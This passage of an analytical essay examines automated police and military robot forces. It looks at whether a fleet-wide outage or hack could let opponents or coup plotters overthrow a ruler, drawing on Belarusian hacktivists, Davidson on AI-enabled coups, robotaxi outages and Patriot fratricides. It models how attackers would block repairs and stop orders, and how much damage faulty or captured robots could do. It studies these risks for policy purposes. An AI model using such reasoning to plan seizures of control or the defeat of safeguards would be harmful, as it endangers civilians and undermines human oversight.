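The time people would have to respond depends on how long the failure lasts, which can range from minutes to weeks. In November 2026 the Belarusian company ActiveCloud disclosed a ransomware attack on a Tuesday and had restored its main services by Friday, according to *Ransomware attack on Belarusian cloud firm disrupts businesses for days* (Antoniuk, 2026). The table compares the duration of this and earlier repairs with the time people have taken to mobilise or advance.

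| Time | Repairs | Uprisings and advances |
|---|---|---|
| About a minute | restarting a Patriot battery | |
| Hours | Starlink in July 2025; Portland's emergency dispatch | Petrograd's mutineers grew from 10,000 to 60,000 in a day |
| Three days | ActiveCloud's main services | |
| About a week | | Iraq's 1991 revolt reached Karbala; the tsar abdicated a week after the first crowds |
| Ten or eleven days | 99% of the computers that CrowdStrike's file crashed | Syrian rebels reached Damascus |
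| Weeks | many of Viasat's modems | |

If the owner can fix a fault with a restart or a message from a central server, the outage will probably end before a crowd can cross the city, but if technicians have to visit every robot, it could last longer than a revolution. An attacker who wanted a long outage would therefore try to stop the robots from accepting repairs.

The uprisings in the table may also overstate how long an uprising would take, because the crowds and rebels faced forces that still worked at first. People facing frozen robots could move much faster once they believed the robots would stay frozen.

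A robot force returns to service in full once it is repaired, but an army that has defected does not. Mutinous soldiers may face a court martial if they return to their posts, so they have a strong reason to make sure the ruler falls. Robots have no such reason and will obey the same person as before unless someone has changed their orders.

People who act during an outage have to do something that the repair won't undo, such as arresting the ruler, seizing the keys that sign orders or wrecking the robots. Suppose 1,000 robots freeze, and people need six hours to organise before they can wreck 20 an hour. In a 12-hour outage they would wreck 120, and the other 880 would return to service. They would need a 31-hour outage to wreck half the force.

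An outage that is too short could leave the opposition worse off than no outage at all, because the ruler would have a fresh list of opponents, like the one in the "Street Riots" database, and a working force to arrest them. Anyone who expected the robots to be back by evening would have good reason to stay at home, however much they hated the regime. Unlike a mutiny, in which each defection makes the next one safer, an outage becomes more dangerous for opponents as the repair gets closer.

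### Who would use the gap

Officers with a plan are better placed than crowds to exploit a short outage. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, explains that plotters with a tenth of the armed forces can win if the rest do nothing. An outage would guarantee that the robots did nothing. A few hundred armed officers who knew when it would start might need only an hour or two to take the palace and the command centre. Once the robots restarted, officers who held the ruler's keys would control the entire force.

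A junta with powerful AI might be harder to remove than earlier juntas. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers could not run the country without the cooperation of the rest of society. Davidson expects powerful AI to weaken this constraint, so a new junta would have less reason to give up power.

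Foreign governments could intervene during the outage. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that protests in Belarus drew up to 500,000 people and that the Kremlin helped Lukashenko crush them. Shemetovets says that before acting inside Belarus, her group has to ask whether Russia is too weak to send troops. Freezing the ruler's robots would not disable an ally's army across the border. A hostile neighbour might also cause the outage as cover for an invasion, then install its own ruler.

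Criminals might never trigger the fault. The railway attack used ransomware, which gangs normally use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. A gang with a working exploit for a robot army would probably find that the ruler was the highest bidder. The ruler would pay the gang and repair the fault, and the public would never learn about it.

The full argument is weak for any single attempt because all five premises must hold. If each premise had a 50% chance of being true once the earlier ones held, the chance that all five held would be about 3%. Nobody knows the real figures, but even a fairly hopeful 80% for each would give only about a 33% chance.

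A tyranny might last for decades, however. If its opponents made one attempt a year for 20 years, each with a 3% chance of success, they would have close to an even chance of succeeding at least once. Their chances would be lower if failed attempts revealed flaws that the ruler could repair.

### Would fear restrain a ruler?

A shared weakness might restrain a ruler even if nobody exploited it. A ruler who feared that every robot could stop at once might keep some people in the force, and would then have to care about their opinion, as Hume's emperors did. Or the ruler might govern less harshly, so that fewer people would rush into the streets if the robots stopped.

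Some rulers fear hackers. In March 2022 Lukashenko said that everyone trembles at nuclear weapons "but cyberweapons are even more terrifying". He may have exaggerated the threat to justify his crackdown. Either way, he did not release the prisoners whose freedom the railway hackers had demanded.

The Cyber Partisans also wanted to deter people further down the hierarchy. In a Washington Post article reposted by the Belarusian news site Charter 97, a representative said the group wanted to discourage security forces from abuses and harsh crackdowns. Leaking officers' names might do this, because officers could be shamed by their neighbours or one day stand trial, but it would have no effect on a robot.

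Deterring a ruler with an exploit is harder than deterring an enemy with a nuclear weapon. A country can test one weapon and still have the rest, but hackers who demonstrate an exploit may show the ruler what to repair. If they keep it secret, the ruler may not believe it exists. Shemetovets says that her group can't disclose its most successful hacks because it has to protect its access, so those hacks don't deter anyone. A group's reputation for breaking into systems might still make a ruler nervous about flaws that no one has demonstrated.

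A nervous ruler could also respond by watching the technicians more closely. Suppose a total outage has a 2% chance of happening each year and half of all outages would bring the ruler down, so the yearly risk of overthrow is 1%. Concessions that halved the chance of an outage turning into a revolution would cut that risk to 0.5%, and so would surveillance that halved the chance of an outage. Watching a few hundred technicians is much easier than satisfying millions of citizens, and the ruler doesn't have to give anything up.

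Evidence from Belarus mostly supports this gloomier prediction. In late 2021 its Supreme Court outlawed the Cyber Partisans as terrorists. Security agents searched the home of Azarau's 68-year-old mother, and police visited people who had phoned her. Shemetovets says that a cyberattack on state services can set off a "cleansing" as the regime searches for insiders. She counts the resulting instability as a gain, but the searches may also harm innocent employees. The Economist's *Meet the hackers* reported that crackdowns had driven many Belarusians out of dissident politics and led some of those who remained to consider more radical methods. The regime was already repressing its opponents before the hacks, so it is impossible to tell how much the hacks increased the repression.

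Surveillance can also backfire by driving away skilled workers. By March 2021, almost 40 Belarusian IT companies had moved to Ukraine to escape the repression, according to Euromaidan Press, and the regime now lacks the specialists it needs to protect its networks. A ruler who terrified programmers could end up with a robot force full of unrepaired flaws. The obvious solution would be to have AI systems maintain the robots. That would remove some of the last people whose opinion the ruler depended on, but the maintenance systems could have shared faults of their own.

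### Refusing an order and breaking a machine

People who refuse an order usually object to what they are told to do. Azarau, for example, spent more than two decades in the police, working on cases such as human trafficking, and left over election fraud and orders to attack peaceful protesters. A fault that stopped a robot force from beating protesters would also stop it from pulling people out of a burning building. More soldiers are likely to refuse to carry out a massacre than to enforce a curfew, but a software flaw is no easier to exploit when the order is for a massacre.

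A ruler can also learn what to change when soldiers refuse orders. After the French mutinies of 1917, the army's new commander postponed the kind of large offensive the soldiers had refused to join. When robots freeze, the ruler learns of no complaint unless the people who froze them state one, as the Cyber Partisans did with the railway. In that case, the hackers judged what the government was doing wrong. In an automated state, a decision once made by thousands of soldiers and police could pass to ten people with an exploit, whom nobody chose and whose aims might differ greatly from the public's.

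Human refusal is also an unreliable limit. Nearly all of Belarus's police stayed loyal in 2020, and imperial guards often served cruel emperors for good pay. If the police would obey almost any order, replacing them with robots that hackers might stop could slightly improve the opposition's chances. But where many soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd, replacing them would remove a check that any of them could exercise. The remaining check would depend on hackers with rare skills, a flaw that hasn't been repaired, and a slow repair once they exploit it.

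## The danger to civilians when a whole force fails

A robot force that fails, whether by accident or because someone made it fail, could harm civilians in three ways. The robots might stop and leave people unprotected. Someone else might capture and use them. Or they might keep working but use force against the wrong people. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that a failed weapon may still function "in a very altered way".

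### When the police stop

Human police have occasionally stopped work in large numbers at once. On 7 October 1969 Montreal's officers went on strike for about 16 hours. Robbers hit at least six banks, rioters looted around 100 shops, and two people died before soldiers and provincial police restored order. Much of the violence came from an existing feud between taxi drivers and an airport limousine company, so losing the police does not always lead to riots. In January 1971 most of New York's patrol officers refused routine work for nearly a week, and the city stayed fairly calm. But they still responded to serious emergencies, and detectives and senior officers covered for them. Robots stopped by a shared fault could not respond even to emergencies.

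### Robotaxis that stopped together

Stopped machines can also block roads and delay emergency crews, as driverless taxis did in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 30% of the city. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo driverless taxis stalled at dark traffic lights or in traffic lanes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's whole fleet in the city at about 1,000, so the authority may have counted some cars more than once. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At least 63 times, someone had to retrieve a car by hand.

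The cars were working properly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the requests piled up, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

In a hypothetical fleet, 1,000 cars share 20 remote helpers, each of whom can answer one request a minute. If each car asks for help once every two hours, the helpers receive about eight requests a minute and can easily keep up. In a blackout, each car needs help after every 20 minutes of driving. The queue then grows until about 600 cars are stopped in the road, each waiting half an hour for help. With 40 helpers, only about 200 cars would be waiting, for five minutes each. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors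 how many remote operators it had relative to the size of its fleet.

Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, published a comment noting that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets might require moving particular cars first. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, called the failure "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive.

Robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan lost contact with their operator, the technology company Baidu, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 of them stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that Baidu had more than 1,000 in the city, so the fault probably did not stop most of the fleet. Some cars stopped in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides, according to Tech Brew (2026), and other vehicles hit several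 of them. One passenger's 20-minute journey took nearly two hours after his car stopped on an elevated road, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. The police said that nobody was injured, and none of these reports mentions a blocked ambulance or fire engine.

凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, says that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" routine that made them stop where they were. Baidu had still not published the cause by September, when some of its cars were back on Wuhan's roads after four months, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A city can manage for four months without robotaxis but not without its police.

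A fleet can also stall without any fault in its software or its network. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars caught in San Francisco's holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The same week, the American road-safety regulator said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded that their makers solve it (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

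Most police robots are smaller than cars and would block less of the road than stalled taxis, but an armed one could be more dangerous to approach. If it stopped responding, it might be harmless, or it might fire at anyone who came near. Scharre compares a weapon in this state to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys commands, and notes that many such weapons could have much the same effect as a minefield. An ambulance crew might have to wait for an engineer to declare the street safe.

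### Counting every unit that could fail

Scharre defines a weapon's "damage potential" as the harm it could do, if faulty, before a person can correct it. This depends on how destructive each shot is, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to stop it. Scharre argues that armed forces should also consider "aggregate damage potential", which covers every weapon of the same type operating at one time.

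Suppose a fault makes a police robot use force wrongly once a minute, and a stop order takes ten minutes to arrive. One faulty robot could then use force wrongly ten times. If 2,000 robots have the fault and all of them meet its trigger at once, they could do so 20,000 times. In general, if N robots fail together, each uses force wrongly r times a minute, the stop order takes T minutes, and each robot has enough ammunition for M uses, the most that can happen is

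N × min(rT, M)

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers in brackets. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Most wrongful uses of force |
|---|---|
| One faulty robot | 10 |
| 2,000 faulty robots | 20,000 |
| Each robot carries only four shots | 8,000 |
| The stop order takes one minute | 2,000 |
| Only one robot in ten is armed | 2,000 |
| Only one robot in 100 meets the trigger | 200 |
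| People must approve each use, and wrongly approve one request in 20 | 1,000 |

Limiting ammunition helps only if the robots would run out before the stop order arrived. With 30 shots each, they could still use force wrongly 20,000 times in ten minutes. The tightest limit is a single-use weapon, such as the Harpy, an Israeli drone that can search for enemy radars for more than two and a half hours but destroys itself when it hits one. A faulty Harpy can hit only one wrong target, whereas Scharre notes that a drone with several missiles and the same targeting software could go on to hit others.

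The stop order also has to reach every robot. If 5% of the 2,000 miss it and continue for another three hours, those 100 robots could add 18,000 wrongful uses of force, almost as many as the whole force committed in the first ten minutes. A stop order sent over the network would not reach the robots if the fault had also disconnected them. Scharre points out that today's supervised weapons are mostly on ships, bases and vehicles with people aboard, who can switch them off by hand. A force of 2,000 patrol robots would not have a person beside each one to do this.

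The benefit of human approval is harder to estimate. The last row of the table assumes that people judge 2,000 requests a minute and still catch 95% of the bad ones. If 100 operators each judged six a minute, they would get through only 6,000 requests in ten minutes and wrongly approve 300 of them. The robots would be safer while they waited, as Waymo's cars did, but they would also be slow to act against a real gunman. Operators under pressure to clear the queue might start approving everything. UNIDIR warns that automation can add to people's workload while leaving them less aware of what the machine is doing, so it doubts that human supervision is enough to prevent accidents.

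If somebody captured the robots, the same formula would apply, but the attacker could choose a crowded place and would try to block the stop order. Limiting ammunition would still work until the robots reached a depot, because software can't add bullets to a magazine. But the attacker might prefer to use the robots for arrests and curfews, which need little ammunition.

### The nearest recorded case

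There is no public record of a whole fleet using force wrongly because of a shared fault. The nearest case is probably the Patriot air-defence batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whose errors Scharre describes in detail. On 24 March a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft failed, and the operator accepted the computer's classification and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew. The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it.

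After the Tornado was lost, crews kept the Patriots on standby. But on 2 April a false warning of an incoming missile led an operator to switch a battery to "ready". The operator either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was set to fire automatically. Its missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

The Army had deployed 60 batteries, and Scharre thinks the errors behind the loss of the Tornado could well have happened again. Human approval had not stopped the first mistake, but the crews prevented a massacre by taking back control once they saw that something was wrong. Scharre compares a person in this role to the "circuit breakers" that halt trading when share prices fall too fast.

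The lack of a known worse case is only mildly reassuring, because people still approve most uses of force. An army might also record ten wrongful shootings in ten places as separate accidents when the same software fault caused them all, particularly if nobody compared the software.

### Stopping or carrying on

Designers must decide in advance what a robot will do if it loses contact with the people in charge. Scharre describes three options for armed vehicles. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets a person has already approved, and does not use lethal force even to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also use limited lethal force in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" vehicle goes on choosing new targets by itself.

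If a robot holds its fire, bystanders are protected from its mistakes. In 1999 an American aircrew over Serbia was steering a missile towards what it believed was a radar site. Seconds before impact the crew saw what looked like a church steeple and diverted the missile into an empty field. A robot that had lost contact would have nobody to call off a mistaken strike. It might also misread the situation. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that an armed border patrol might mistake warning shots for an attack.

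A robot that carries on protects the people who depend on it, such as shopkeepers during a riot or a village under attack. It also protects its owner, because an enemy can't disable the force just by jamming its radios. A ruler who feared an uprising would have good reason to choose robots that carry on, even though people in the streets would be safer if the robots stopped.

The best choice for one robot may be wrong when a thousand make it at once. If a patrol robot loses contact and stops, its neighbours can cover its street until a technician arrives, unless every robot in the city has stopped too. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks out of caution when it had just begun operating, and that they worked well in smaller outages. After the San Francisco blackout, it began sending its whole fleet an update to help the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should leave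 fewer cars blocking the road, but if the update makes the cars too bold, the whole fleet will have that fault.

China has also moved towards machines that handle failures by themselves. The final draft of its safety standard for driverless vehicles said that a car must use its own onboard system to handle a lost connection, according to 凤凰网科技. The government has since approved the standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, as Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports. A car that loses its connection can pull over, for example, which is better than stopping in the fast lane or driving on for hours.

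Designers could build a similar compromise into an armed robot by setting a separate rule for each task. After losing contact, the robot could keep directing traffic, calling out warnings and carrying injured people, but lock its gun. It would still be little use against armed attackers, and the lock would have to work even when the rest of the software failed. Letting the robot shoot in self-defence would be risky in a city, where the people approaching it might be curious children or technicians. Scharre suggests that non-lethal measures would usually be enough to stop people from tampering with an unattended vehicle.

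### Fewer mistakes and worse disasters

Even a force that could fail all at once might harm fewer people than the human force it replaced. Waymo's cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries, according to company data cited in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), a summary of a CNN investigation. The investigation also found new problems, including disrupted emergency work and near misses with pedestrians and cyclists. Robots would also not get angry, and they would not take revenge for a dead friend unless programmed to.

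Identical machines are also easier to correct. In June 2026, a Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke, and the company recalled its entire fleet the next month (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke*). When one police officer misjudges a situation, a chief can retrain the others but can't be sure that they will all act on the lesson.

Suppose a city's human police use force wrongly 200 times a year. A robot force makes only 50 such mistakes in an ordinary year, but each year it has a one in 200 chance of a disaster like the one above, with 20,000 wrongful uses of force. Its long-run average is

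50 + 20,000/200 = 150 a year

so the robots do less harm on average. They would also have a 95% chance of going ten years without a disaster. By then their record would be 500 wrongful uses of force, compared with 2,000 for the human police, and almost everyone would think the robots had been a success. The average would favour the human police only if disasters were more common than about one in 133 years, and a ten-year record could not show whether they were.

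Residents who cared only about their own chance of being hurt would prefer the robots, because their average rate of harm is lower. But 20,000 incidents in ten minutes would fill every hospital, and people might die of wounds that are treatable on a normal day. Residents might also never trust the police again. These are good reasons to count one large disaster as worse than the same number of injuries spread over a century, though they don't establish how much worse.

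The city could reduce the worst case without giving up identical robots. If the stop order took one minute instead of ten, a disaster would involve at most 2,000 wrongful uses of force, and the long-run average would fall from 150 a year to 60. Arming only one robot in ten would limit a disaster to the same size, but would leave fewer robots able to deal with an armed attack. Dividing the force between two designs would at best halve the worst case.

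### Under an elected government

None of these calculations depends on who owns the robots. A police robot with a faulty vision model would be as dangerous to a pedestrian in a democracy as anywhere else. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft belonged to a democracy, as would many of the forces most likely to automate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list military AI systems already in service from the United States, Israel, Ukraine, Estonia, Russia and Iran.

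An elected government may be better at limiting the danger than a ruler who governs by force, because courts, journalists and opposition parties can demand changes after an accident. Texas now requires licences and emergency-response plans for driverless fleets after robotaxis blocked emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). An elected government can also leave most of its robots unarmed, which a ruler who depends on force might find harder.

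But voters can weigh the risk only if they know about it. San Francisco's supervisors held a public hearing on the blackout, and Waymo apologised but would not say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. For an armed force, the public would need to know how many robots could fail together, how much ammunition each one carries and how long a stop order would take to reach them all. An army would probably classify all of this, with the reasonable excuse that an enemy would want the same figures.
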